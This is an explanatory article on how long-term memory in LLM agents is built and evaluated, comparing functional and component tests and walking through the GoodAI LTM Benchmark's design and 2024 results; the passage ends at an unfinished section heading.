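# Testing Long-Term Memory in LLM Agents by What They Do, Not How Their Memory Is Built

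## What counts as long-term memory in a language-model agent?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works over many steps or conversations, often using tools to search the web, edit files or place orders. Some agents work on one job for days, and others talk with the same person for months. Users expect something they mentioned in March to still affect what the agent does in June. Engineers call whatever makes this possible long-term memory, and they build it in very different ways.

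A language model answers using its weights and the text in its context window. The weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. They hold general knowledge, such as grammar, the capital of France and how to word a refund request. In an ordinary deployment, they are the same for every user and don't change after training. The context window is the most text the model can take in for one response. Information specific to the current user and task normally has to be in the window for the model to use it.

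Engineers measure the window in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. Everything in a request counts towards the limit. According to *Context windows*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, that includes standing instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and the response itself.

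The model normally keeps nothing between responses. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) call LLMs inherently stateless in their survey of agent memory, *From Storage to Experience*. A chat feels continuous because the surrounding software resends the earlier conversation, including the model's replies, with each new message added at the end. The input therefore grows with every exchange.

Current context windows hold 1,050,000 tokens in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a million in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and up to a million in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. Someone who only chats would take a long time to fill that. A working agent fills it much sooner because its history (everything it has been told and everything it has done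 so far) includes each file it opened and each search result it received. At 50,000 tokens an hour, an agent would reach a million in twenty hours. Anthropic describes its Claude Fable 5 model as staying focused "across millions of tokens" in long tasks, which is several times what the window holds.

When the input alone exceeds the context window, Anthropic's API returns an error. Chat applications can drop the oldest messages instead, and Anthropic offers compaction, which automatically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that even before the limit is reached, accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect it calls context rot.

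Many histories are also split into sessions long before they fill a context window. A session is one continuous conversation or task run, and a new one usually starts without the text of the last. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every session of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, begins with a fresh window. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) imagines a debugging assistant that remembers nothing between sessions. Every Monday it works out the layout of the same code again and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

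### Four ways of carrying information forward

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent in March, "I live at 14 Mill Lane." Five weeks later, while complaining about a broken kettle, the user mentions having moved to 9 Station Road. In June the user writes, "Please send a parcel of that coffee to my home." To send it to the right address, the agent has to use what the user said in the kettle conversation.

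The most direct way is to reread the entire history. The software puts it into the window along with the June message, and the model finds both addresses there, in the order the user gave them. Any of the million-token models above can do this as long as the history fits. Nothing is lost in storage, but the agent has to process all the old text again for every response, and the two sentences that matter may be among hundreds of pages about other things.

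The software can instead keep the history in a database and search it when a request comes in. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a store of text and putting the passages found into the model's context window. A common version converts every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the passages closest to the request. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) names Mem0 and MemOS among the memory products that fetch information by such methods, and Zep and A-MEM among those that link facts in a graph. For the parcel, a search might return the sentence about Mill Lane, the one about Station Road, both or neither. Du's example of a difficult search is the question "Why did that crash?" The agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question.

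A third approach, used by several current products, is to keep summaries or structured notes. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude creates and edits text files that outlast the session. At the start of a new task, it lists the directory, opens the files that look relevant and continues from those notes. An example command in the documentation makes the kind of edit that the kettle conversation calls for, replacing the line "Favorite color: blue" with "Favorite color: green". ChatGPT keeps a list of saved memories, and since April 2025 it has also used a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, to pick out things worth keeping from past chats.

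Notes are short and quick to read, but somebody or something has to decide what goes into them before anyone knows what will matter. A summary of the kettle conversation might well record the fault and the refund but omit the move. Repeated summarising makes this worse. Du gives the example of an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day and condenses its history as it goes. After a week, 350 exchanges have been through at least three rounds of summary, and an instruction from the first day, such as never to touch the production database directly, may survive one round and vanish by the third. The example is hypothetical, but Du says it mirrors reported failures in deployed assistants.

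Finally, the information can go into the model itself. A developer could train the model further on the user's conversations, after which it might produce "9 Station Road" with no text about the address in its context window. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys research designs that do something similar while the model is running. Titans and TTT-E2E adjust some of the model's parameters as new text arrives. Mamba leaves the weights alone and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size internal state, which it updates with each token. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu et al., 2026) points out that memory inside a model is harder to inspect and edit than memory outside it. For example, Mill Lane can be deleted from a text file in one edit, but removing it from the weights may require retraining.

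Practical systems mix these methods. Anthropic suggests running compaction and memory files together, so that the summary keeps the window small while the files preserve what must not get lost. The memory system is the software around the model that writes, keeps and returns information from its history, whatever the mixture. Information enters memory at the write step, and the agent fetches it for use at the read step. Du puts the whole cycle into two equations:

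$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t)$$

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*, such as a message, and takes an action *a*. The model π, with weights θ, chooses the action based on the input, the current goals *g* and what the function *R* reads from the memory *M*. The function *U* then updates the memory using its previous state, the input, the action, what the agent observed afterwards (*o*) and any signal of success (*r*).

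With rereading, *U* just appends and *R* returns everything. With search, *R* picks out a few passages. With notes, most of the processing happens in *U*. Retraining fits the scheme less neatly, since it changes θ and may leave no separate read step. Du also notes the feedback between the two equations. The agent's actions affect what it writes to memory, which then affects its later actions, so one bad entry can mislead it for many steps.

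Systems also differ in what triggers a read or a write. In *Beyond Prompts*, Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues (2024) call a system passive if it reads and writes automatically in a fixed loop, and active if the model decides when to do so. Their example of an active system is MemGPT, a 2023 design that combines notes that are always in the context window with archives the model can choose to search. An active system can also fail because the model never searches the archive, even when the right address is stored there.

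### Memory defined by what it does

Researchers who define memory by how it is built end up studying different systems. Hu and colleagues exclude architectures such as Mamba from agent memory, arguing that they extend what a model can process but do not usually carry information from one task to the next. Zhoubian and colleagues study those architectures and leave out the memory systems that engineers build around a model. Both choices are reasonable for a survey, but neither definition covers every agent that might correctly use what it learned earlier.

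Under a functional definition, an agent has long-term memory to the extent that information it met earlier changes its later behaviour appropriately. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues similarly define long-term memory as "the ability to recall and effectively utilize past information", and they add that systems may have this ability in different degrees. An agent that searches, one that keeps notes and one with altered weights all qualify if they later behave correctly. An agent that rereads everything also qualifies under this definition, although it is disputed whether rereading should count as long-term memory.

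The word "appropriately" matters because an agent can remember something and still use it badly. An agent that mentions Station Road in every reply has changed its behaviour because of something it learned, but the change is unhelpful. If the June parcel were a present for the user's sister, the user's own address would be the wrong one to fill in, even if the agent recalled it accurately.

There is no agreed threshold for "long-term" memory. A useful measure is the memory span, which is the number of tokens of history over which the information needed for a test is spread. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues tested models available in 2024 with spans from 2,000 to 500,000 tokens, which they could set independently of any model's context window.

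Three abilities fall under the definition, and the address separates them.

Remembering is the simplest. In late March, before the move, the user asks, "What address do you have for me?" and the agent answers, "14 Mill Lane". To give that answer, the agent must have kept the sentence containing the address in the write step and retrieved it in the read step.

Answering the same question in May requires updating, because the history now contains two statements about the user's home and only the newer one is correct. Mill Lane has become a stale memory, stored information that was once true and no longer is. Luo and colleagues observe that outdated knowledge often fails without any overt sign, because it still looks relevant to the question. "I live at 14 Mill Lane" matches a search for the user's address as well as before, and quite possibly better than a passing remark in a complaint about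 a kettle. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's saved memories tended to go stale in this way.

An agent can update its memory without erasing the old information. If the user asks in June where the first kettle went, the answer is still Mill Lane. An agent that overwrote that address in its notes can't answer, but one that kept both addresses with their dates can answer questions about either.

The request "Please send a parcel of that coffee to my home" tests whether the agent uses what it remembers. It contains no question about the past, so the agent has to recognise that it needs an address, fetch the current one and enter it in the order. An agent that could answer "9 Station Road" to a direct question could still fail here by asking the user for the address again or leaving an old default in the delivery form. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives a milder example,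 in which a user once said that they like Thai food and ChatGPT may take this into account when they later ask what to have for lunch.

OpenAI scores factual recall and adherence to users' preferences separately. Between 2025 and 2026, recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% and adherence from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to company figures in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Adherence was lower in both years, which fits the idea that acting on a fact is harder than repeating it. But the two scores measure different things, so the gap between them is not the share of facts that ChatGPT recalled and then ignored.

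The abilities depend on one another only loosely. If the agent sends the parcel to Mill Lane, it may have failed to store the move, to prefer the newer address, or to consult its notes at all. Even if it correctly sends the parcel to Station Road, it may not be able to handle a change of address, because an agent that had lost the entire March conversation would know only the Station Road address.

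### General knowledge and long documents

An agent that handles the order also relies on knowledge it didn't learn from this user, such as what a parcel is and that deliveries need a street and a number. It learned these things in training and would still know them if its entire interaction history were erased. Long-term memory in the functional sense covers only what depends on that history. This can include information stored in the weights. If a developer retrains a model on the April conversation, the model's knowledge of Station Road is a memory because it came from an interaction. Zhoubian and colleagues similarly exclude the fixed weights from pretraining, even though those weights encode knowledge, and include designs that keep changing during use.

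Reading one long document in a single pass differs from using long-term memory. Finding the clause on late payment in a 300-page contract can be difficult, and a large context window helps, but the model receives the text and the question together and doesn't have to retain anything after it responds. The shopping agent, by contrast, received the new address two months before anyone needed it, in a conversation about something else, and had to handle other requests in between. Han and colleagues call long-context work capacity-centred and memory lifecycle-centred, because memory involves deciding what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete.

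The same reasoning applies to RAG over a fixed collection, such as a product manual. Hu and colleagues distinguish classical RAG, which searches static sources, from agent memory, which takes in new information from the agent's own interactions. They admit that the boundary has blurred. Many developers who call their projects agent memory report results on question answering over long documents, where no user's circumstances change.

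## Why test what an agent does rather than how its memory is built?

A functional test controls what an agent receives and scores only what it says or does. For the shopping agent, a tester plays the user, mentions Mill Lane in one session and the move to Station Road in another, orders the coffee some weeks later and checks the address on the parcel. A component test checks one internal part, so the tester might look for "9 Station Road" in the agent's notes or check whether a search for the user's address returned the right sentence.

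GoodAI, a company that builds agents meant to keep learning from their users, made the case for functional tests in February 2024. In *Introducing GoodAI LTM Benchmark*, Castillo, Davidson and colleagues (2024) describe trying one memory method after another on the same problem and being unable to tell which worked best. Most of the benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) they could find measured a particular technique, such as database search. Their position was "How does your agent work? We don't care," and they wanted a benchmark that would still apply after a complete redesign of the agent.

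### The argument, premise by premise

Memory designs change faster than tests. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) treats every memory as a plain-text entry and compares the entries a system has stored with a correct list. Within a year, researchers had built several systems that keep what they learn in a model's weights, where there are no entries to compare, including *RPMem* (2026) and the one described in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Such systems can still meet GoodAI's requirement that the agent can hold a written conversation. But GoodAI's tests become easier as models improve. The longest ones spread the relevant information over 500,000 tokens, which was more than most models of 2024 could take in at once, but several current models can.

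Users depend on what an agent does. A correct note about someone's coffee order doesn't help them if the agent never reads it. Testing behaviour therefore covers most of what people want from an agent's memory, but not all of it. Someone who asks an agent to delete an old address wants it gone from storage, and an agent that only stopped mentioning the address could pass a behavioural test without deleting it.

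An agent needs access to information to use it, but access alone is not enough. Castillo and colleagues drew this conclusion partly from GPT-4 Turbo, which in early 2024 failed to get full marks on conversations of about 14,000 tokens, although its context window held 128,000. Some of that failure occurred because the test left out necessary information. One task was to recall a joke told at a particular time, but the conversation had no timestamps.

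Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide newer and better evidence in *Route to Remember*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, HaluMem's correct list of facts about each user and asked it 1,438 questions. The model answered 64.0% correctly overall, but only 34.4% of those that involved generalising from a fact or applying it. The marking allowed no partial credit, which probably lowers both figures somewhat.

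The remaining premise is that only a shared behavioural test can compare memory systems with different designs. Fang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for each user, a small set of added weights that modifies a model without changing its original weights. With no history in its context window, the adapted model answered 59.9% of the same questions correctly. The unadapted model scored 47.8% when it searched a database of extracted facts, and 51.9% when its window held as many of those facts as would fit. When the researchers repeated the questions 80 sessions later, the adapter had fallen to 32.4% and search only to 40.1%, so search now scored higher. Nobody could have learned this by inspecting the two stores, because the adapter has no entries to compare with those in the database.

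Psychologists test human memory through behaviour because they can't observe what a person has stored. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) explicitly compares this with testing memory in agents. In experiments from the 1950s, people learned to associate a cue, A, with B and then with C. Still answering B after learning C showed that the old association was interfering with the new one, while answering C when asked for the earlier partner showed the reverse. An agent can confuse the user's two addresses in the same two ways.

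The parallel with psychology only partly supports functional tests. A psychologist has little alternative, but an engineer can often read an agent's files, copy the agent and replay the same history with one sentence changed. Lack of access is a good reason for functional testing when the product is closed or the memory is in the weights. In other cases, the argument for functional testing has to rest on the other premises.

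### Where a test can attach

The outermost place to test an agent's memory is the exchange of messages with the whole agent. GoodAI's benchmark works there, and even includes an interface for human participants. An agent can take part whether it rereads its history, searches it, keeps notes or changes its weights. A memory library can take part only after someone connects it to a language model. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues also had to leave out some older designs whose models could continue a text but couldn't sustain a conversation. The score measures the model, the memory system and the standing instructions together.

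A tester can instead connect to the memory system alone. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) requires each system to provide three functions. One stores a conversation, one takes a question and returns the most relevant memories, and one lists everything in storage. The test program stores some conversations, requests memories for a question and pastes them into the prompt of a reader model, a language model that uses them to answer the question. The reader is always GPT-5 mini, so that a memory system can't score higher just because a stronger model writes its answers. The test program uses the full listing only to diagnose mistakes.

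This interface suits systems such as Mem0 and A-MEM, which store text and return passages. It is awkward for an agent that searches, reads the results and decides to search again, because the test program makes only one request and accepts the result. Garg and colleagues concede that the interface may also be hard to use with learned memory or memory in fine-tuned weights.

Component tests assume the most about how an agent's memory is built. HaluMem's extraction test requires the list of entries that a system produced from the dialogue, and its updating test requires a record of how those entries changed. The results table in *MemReader* (2026) gives Zep, which stores facts in a graph, 47.3% for correct updates and 55.5% for correct answers, but leaves all its extraction scores blank. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates storage, extraction,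 retrieval and maintenance separately. It defines the memory it studies as information outside the model's weights and context window. This definition excludes agents that reread everything or retrain themselves, although the paper does include rereading as a baseline.

### Memory in the weights

The system that Ren and colleagues built, TMEM, shows what each kind of test can reach. When its working text grows too long, the agent writes question-and-answer pairs about the session so far, trains an adapter on them and clears the text. Ren and colleagues compare this step with what an ordinary summarising agent does:

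$$\text{TMEM:}\quad (m, \Delta, h) \rightarrow (\varnothing,\ \mathcal{T}(\Delta, a),\ \varnothing)$$

$$\text{Summarising agent:}\quad (m, \Delta, h) \rightarrow (a,\ \Delta,\ \varnothing)$$

Here *m* is the text memory, Δ the change to the weights, *h* the working text, *a* what the agent has just written, and 𝒯 a short round of training. The summarising agent carries *a* forward as text, while TMEM carries forward only the altered weights.

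A test of the whole agent works without difficulty when the memory is held in an adapter, and Ren and colleagues scored TMEM on the same conversations and search tasks as agents that summarise or retrieve. Under MemFail's interface, the retrieval function would have nothing to return, and the fixed reader would lack the adapter. In a component test, a tester could check the question-and-answer pairs for Station Road, because they are text. To find out whether training had then stored the address in the weights, the tester would in practice have to ask the model, which is a functional test.

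The problem is harder to notice with mixed designs, because an unsuitable test still produces a score. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026) describes CLAM, in which a separate network converts past sessions into an adapter while an ordinary search supplies exact passages. An insert-and-query test with a fixed reader would in effect score only the search. The paper's runs with one part removed suggest how much that test would miss. On LoCoMo, a widely used set of questions about long conversations, CLAM with the model Qwen3-4B scored 51.6% with both parts and 40.6% with search alone. On LongMemEval-S, whose questions concern many separate chat sessions, it scored 43.4% and 41.6%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance on 173 questions.

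Researchers who work on weight memory give every design the same starting model as a substitute for a fixed reader. This is reasonable, but the training can teach a way of answering as well as facts. Fang and colleagues included training examples in which the right response was that the user had never supplied the information. Without these examples, accuracy on questions about unrecorded facts fell from 88% to 1%. The adapter had learned a habit of declining and could not check what it had stored. When it failed to decline, it invented specific salaries and body weights.

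### The case for opening the system

An engineer whose agent has sent the coffee to Mill Lane needs to know what to repair. Chen and colleagues set out why a final answer can't supply this. They describe a memory system as a chain of operations:

$$\hat{M} = U(E(D)), \qquad \hat{y}_j = A\big(R(\hat{M}, q_j),\ q_j\big)$$

*E* extracts facts from the dialogue *D*, *U* updates the store, *R* retrieves what seems relevant to question *q*, and the model *A* produces an answer *ŷ*. Accuracy is the share of the *J* answers that match the correct ones, *y\**. If the agent addresses a parcel to an old address on Mill Lane, any of the four steps could be at fault. Extraction may have missed the remark about moving, updating may have left Mill Lane marked as current, retrieval may have returned the wrong sentence, or the model may have failed to use the right one. Each fault lowers accuracy by the same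 amount but needs a different repair.

Functional tests can also disagree with one another. In *MELT*, Lin (2026) tested how two memory systems handle changing facts, and ShisaD passed 95.4% of the cases while Memobase passed 44.6%. On LoCoMo, Memobase scored higher, with 42.0% to ShisaD's 6.2%. These were single preliminary runs and Lin's team built ShisaD, so the exact sizes of the gaps mean little. But an engineer who had only these four scores would not know what to change in either system. MELT scores stored memories directly when a system can export them, and Lin calls judging a closed system by its behaviour "inherently weaker". Neither ShisaD nor Memobase offered a full export.

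The most persuasive evidence for examining how memory is built comes from Zhou and colleagues, who changed one module of a system at a time. They ran three versions of LightMem that were identical except that one stored the user's exact words, one a compressed version and one a summary. On LoCoMo, the scores for word overlap with the correct answer were 38.9 with exact words, 38.6 with compression and 15.6 with summaries, so compression seemed harmless. But on LongMemEval, the share of answers containing the expected text was 26.0% with exact words, 10.7% with compression and 11.7% with summaries. Comparing finished products could not have isolated this effect, because they differ in several modules at once.

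### How much behaviour can reveal about causes

In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026) try to test how well an agent has organised its knowledge without inspecting its notes. Memory systems organise information too differently to be judged by one internal standard, so the researchers score only final answers. Their benchmark, StructMemEval, has 207 scenarios of 10 to 500 messages, with problems that are simple for someone with well-kept notes and nearly impossible without them. In some, the agent must piece together a family tree from remarks about individual relatives. In others, it must work out who owes whom after many shared expenses, keep track of a user who moves house, or judge someone's tastes from a long record of films and books.

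On the 51 longest scenarios, all run with Gemini 3.1 Pro, an agent that could only search past messages averaged 6%, Mem0 averaged 30%, and Mem-agent, which keeps its notes in text files, averaged 59%. Mem-agent scored only 16% on shared expenses.

To find out why an agent fails, Shutova and colleagues repeat the scenario with a hint about how a person would arrange the notes. If the agent now succeeds, it can maintain a suitable structure but didn't choose one unprompted. If it still fails, it is probably maintaining or using the structure incorrectly. Hints often helped a good deal, but DeepSeek V4 Flash still scored zero on the expense problems. The tester can diagnose failures this way from behaviour alone, because the only thing that changes is what the agent receives.

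Testing only what an agent does has limits. A few hundred short messages fit easily into a current context window, so a model might reread them all and work out the structure only when asked. Its correct answer would then not show how it stores information. Shutova and colleagues also opened the agents' files to see in detail what had gone wrong. One agent had labelled each of the user's neighbours as a neighbour in a separate file. When the user moved to Montreal, the agent changed the user's location but not the labels, and then counted both old and new neighbours. In the expense problems, one agent entered the same 18-euro round of drinks twice, and another file listed a sandwich that nobody had bought.

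A tester cannot tell from a single score why an agent failed, but can narrow down the causes with a series of controlled tests. Besides giving hints, the tester can supply only the relevant evidence, which is called an oracle control. An agent that still fails has a problem other than finding the information. Even the module swaps by Zhou and colleagues are partly functional tests, because the researchers altered LightMem's internals but judged each change by the resulting answers.

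Good components don't guarantee good answers either. In the HaluMem results reported in *MemReader*, the paper's larger extraction model recovered 96.6% of the facts and made 94.6% of the updates correctly, the best figure on both measures, but MemOS gave more correct answers. Inspecting the final contents of memory also can't always identify which step lost a fact, so if a system garbles a fact and then stores nothing, Garg and colleagues count a storage error by convention. Functional tests are the right way to decide whether an agent remembers, but component tests, where the design permits them, are often a quicker way to find out what to fix.

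### Extravagant designs and imperfect interfaces

An agent could pass a functional test by using excessive computation, for instance by rebuilding its entire memory after every message. Zhou and colleagues found large differences among real systems. On a combined scale of answer quality from 0 to 100, MemTree scored 63.5 and took 15.9 seconds per question, including the time to build its memory. Zep scored above 84 but took 155 seconds. Scoring answers alone would rank Zep higher without accounting for the extra time.

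A tester can measure the time, tokens and money an agent uses without examining how its memory is built. GoodAI reported speed and cost beside its scores in 2024. It is harder to decide how to spread the resources used to write a memory over the times an agent uses it. Fang and colleagues estimate that their adapters take about 150 million extra tokens to prepare but save about 240,000 per question compared with rereading, so they make up for the extra tokens after about 600 questions. Compared with search, which already uses few tokens, this takes on the order of 100,000 questions. Neither estimate includes the computation for training.

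The objection that no interface is fully neutral is correct. GoodAI's rules allow an agent to write only once in reply to each message. If the shopping agent noticed, the evening before dispatch, that the parcel still carried the Mill Lane address, writing to the user to check would be a good use of its memory, but it would break the rules. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues test memory for future actions, for example by telling the agent to add a quotation to a particular later reply, but the tester's messages still set the timing. An agent that tidies its memory in the background could also perform worse if a tester sends it several months of conversation in an hour.

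These rules restrict how an agent communicates but not how it stores information, so they bias the test much less than requiring plain-text entries. Testers can also loosen them by running a simulated clock and letting the agent send messages at any time. MELT partly does this, with operations for advancing time and running memory maintenance. However, a system must support each extra operation to take part, so a test that allows unprompted action may exclude some of the simpler agents that GoodAI's test would accept.

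## How does a memory test work if it only exchanges messages with the agent?

The GoodAI LTM (long-term memory) Benchmark is a program that plays the user, holds one long conversation with an agent and scores the replies. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues require only that the agent can communicate in written English and that it sends exactly one reply to each message it receives and no other messages. All the benchmark scores below are from 2024 and apply to that year's models.

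### One conversation, many unfinished tests

The program first sends the agent a message announcing a long-term memory benchmark and asking for extremely brief answers. In the tests that follow, one message adds toothpaste to the user's shopping list, and the next gives the user's name as Liam. Much later, other messages change both the list and the name.

Most tests consist of a few informative messages followed by a question. According to GoodAI, whoever runs the benchmark chooses one target memory span for all the tests, counted from the first informative message to the question. The program then spreads each test's messages evenly over that span, aiming to cover at least 90% of it. In one test of name changes, the agent receives the first name at the start, four more at 18, 36, 54 and 72% of the span, and the question at 90%. With a span of 500,000 tokens, the agent learns a new name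 every 90,000 tokens and has to list all five after 450,000.

The program fills the gaps between a test's messages mainly with messages from other tests, because irrelevant text would cost money without testing anything. This practice is called interleaving. For example, when a test about names is interleaved with one about a shopping list, each test's messages distract the agent from the other test.

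A scheduler decides which message comes next. After sending a message, a test can ask to wait until some minutes have passed or until the conversation reaches a certain point in its span. The scheduler then follows four rules:

- Tests that could interfere with each other, such as two shopping lists, never run at the same time.
- A test keeps sending messages until it ends or asks to wait.
- Tests that have finished waiting go ahead of tests that have not started.
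- If no test can continue or start, the scheduler moves the clock forward or sends filler.

Moving the clock means changing the time the agent's software reads from the computer. This works only if the agent runs on the same machine as the program, so by default the program waits in real time. The filler is a list of trivia questions and answers, and the agent has to extract the answers. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues gave the agent this task because, in early trials, agents that received long monologues tended to disengage and then failed to answer later questions. For a plain language model, the program saves money by writing the expected reply to the filler into the conversation rather than having the model generate it.

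The content of the tests is fixed in advance, but the conversation varies somewhat between agents. A long-winded agent takes up more of the span with its own replies, so it receives less filler. In some tests, the next message also depends on what the agent just said.

Each scenario comes up several times, and the agent must not confuse one round with the next. In the first release, in February 2024, the program wiped the agent's memory between conversations. The second, which GoodAI's *LTM Benchmark* (2024) describes, puts everything into one conversation and tells the agent to forget the previous test. After this change, the scores of GoodAI's own two agents fell steeply on the shopping list and the list of names. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, recalled the first set of names correctly and then mixed them into its later answers. The scoring rule for names penalises this:

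$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct names}}{\max(\text{names expected},\ \text{names given})}$$

An agent that lists the five right names and five from the previous round scores 5/10. It has remembered all ten names but not the user's instruction to disregard the earlier five.

### Four scenarios

The shopping-list test checks whether an agent can combine a series of changes into one current state. In the standard version, the list changes six times. Each change adds or removes one to three of an item, and some are indirect, such as a remark that the user has bought two potatoes. At the end, the program sends a request for the current list with quantities. The score averages three parts, based on how many items the agent returned, how many were correct and whether it invented any.

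An agent can pass this test without searching for anything. In GoodAI's April 2024 runs, Claude 3 Opus repeated the whole list after every change, so an up-to-date copy was never far back in the conversation. A functional test rightly gives full credit for this, because the agent is in effect keeping notes in the chat.

The jokes test checks whether an agent can find a memory by when it happened. The program tells four jokes, between 30 minutes and four hours apart, and then asks which one it told roughly 2 hours and 13 minutes ago, for example. It searches the reply for the text of the right joke. If it finds none, GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the reply identifies the joke in other words, and the agent scores one or zero. The messages carry no timestamps, so a model that only has the conversation must guess, but GoodAI's memory system adds its own. In runs of the test by itself, Claude 3 Opus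 named one joke out of three correctly. With GoodAI's memory system it named all three, largely because it had the timestamps.

The quotes test measures whether the agent remembers to do something later. The program gives the agent a line by a well-known author and asks it to append the line to, for example, its third reply, counting its reply to this request as the first. The program then moves on to other tests. If the next message gives the user's name and the one after asks for the user's favourite colour, the agent should name the colour and then add the quote. The agent gets full credit if the quote appears in that reply and in no earlier one, and no credit otherwise.

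The trigger-response test gives the agent a standing rule, such as answering "Here is a tissue for you" whenever the user sneezes. The program later sends three messages in which the user sneezes, with other exchanges in between, and gives a third of the credit for each correct response. It first measures how much of the expected wording appears in the reply, and if the overlap is too small, it uses GPT-4 Turbo to find the relevant sentence. This was one of the easiest scenarios. Most failures occurred after the rule had dropped out of the context window, and a common failure was to respond to the first two sneezes but miss the third.

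In the other seven scenarios, the agent has to give the user's latest favourite colour, list the user's names, describe a route through a town, work out what a character in a story believes, decode three messages about a secret meeting, pick the next chapter of a book, or play a restaurant customer whose meal goes wrong.

### What the 2024 runs found

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues ran each of the 11 scenarios three times and averaged the results. Each scenario is worth one point, so the maximum score is 11. They ran the scenarios in isolation, with no interleaving or filler, then at five spans from 2,000 to 500,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens they left out the book scenario, whose chapters alone are about 8,000 tokens, so the maximum there is 10. "With memory" in the table means with GoodAI's memory system, which combines a searchable database with a page of notes.

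| System (2024) | Window | Isolated | 2,000 | 32,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 128,000 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini with memory | 16,384 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus with memory | 16,384 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
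| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

GPT-4o's score fell from 7.6 in isolation to 5.9 at 2,000 tokens, partly because of the missing scenario. On the ten scenarios common to both runs, the published results for individual tests add up to 7.2 in isolation, so the loss on those scenarios was about 1.3 points. The score then changed little up to 200,000 tokens and fell to 0.9 at 500,000, where most of the necessary information lay outside GPT-4o's window. The remaining score doesn't require a long memory, because the colour test needs only the latest colour, which may still be in the window, and the restaurant test gives some credit for ordering a drink from a menu in the same message.

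Castillo-Bolado and colleagues see interleaving as a key reason for the drop between isolation and 2,000 tokens, but their detailed results suggest it isn't the whole explanation. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 8.2 to 1.9. It earned credit in six scenarios in the first round, then scored zero in the second and third rounds on everything except ordering the drink. The later rounds may have gone so much worse because the conversation outgrew the model's 8,000-token window, or because an early mistake spread.

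To isolate the effect of switching tasks, a tester needs to give the agent an earlier conversation in both conditions being compared. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) does this for models that handle images as well as text. It compares a model's score after a history from a different task with its score after a history from the same task, so the presence of extra text can't explain the difference. GoodAI's isolated runs remove both the switching and the extra text, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

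Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored higher at 120,000 tokens than at 32,000, so longer spans were also not always harder. GoodAI saw a similar rise in its memory agents in April 2024 and suggested that wider spacing helps a database store each fact separately, but that can't explain the rise in models without a database. Scores may also rise because the number of tests stays the same as the span grows, so a larger share of the conversation is harmless trivia and a smaller share is competing names and lists. Chance could also account for rises of this size.

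### Does a short window with memory match a long one?

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues conclude that models with small context windows and a memory system perform as well as or better than models with larger windows. At a span of 500,000 tokens, this holds for models whose windows were too small to cover it. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.4 alone and 4.7 with a memory system and a window one-eighth the size.

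It doesn't hold for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window was big enough for every span. At 500,000 tokens, Gemini scored 6.1 and the best memory-equipped agent, Claude 3 Opus, scored 4.9. The standard deviations were 1.3 and 1.0, so that gap alone could be due to chance. But Gemini also beat the best memory-equipped agent by 1.2 or 1.3 points at 32,000, 120,000 and 200,000 tokens.

Gemini may have been a better model for these tests, so comparing one model with and without memory is more informative. Claude 3 Opus scored 1.7 points higher without the memory system at both 32,000 and 120,000 tokens, when the history still fitted in its context window. It did better with memory at 200,000 tokens, where the span reached the size of the window, and at 500,000. The choice of memory system also mattered. At 500,000 tokens, GPT-4o-mini scored 2.0 with MemGPT, which leaves the model to decide when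 to search its archives. That was less than half its score with GoodAI's system.

Memory also reduced cost. In the March 2024 release, GoodAI's agents reached 92% of Claude 3 Opus's score at 6% of the cost, because they processed at most 8,000 tokens at a time.

### Low scores that have little to do with forgetting

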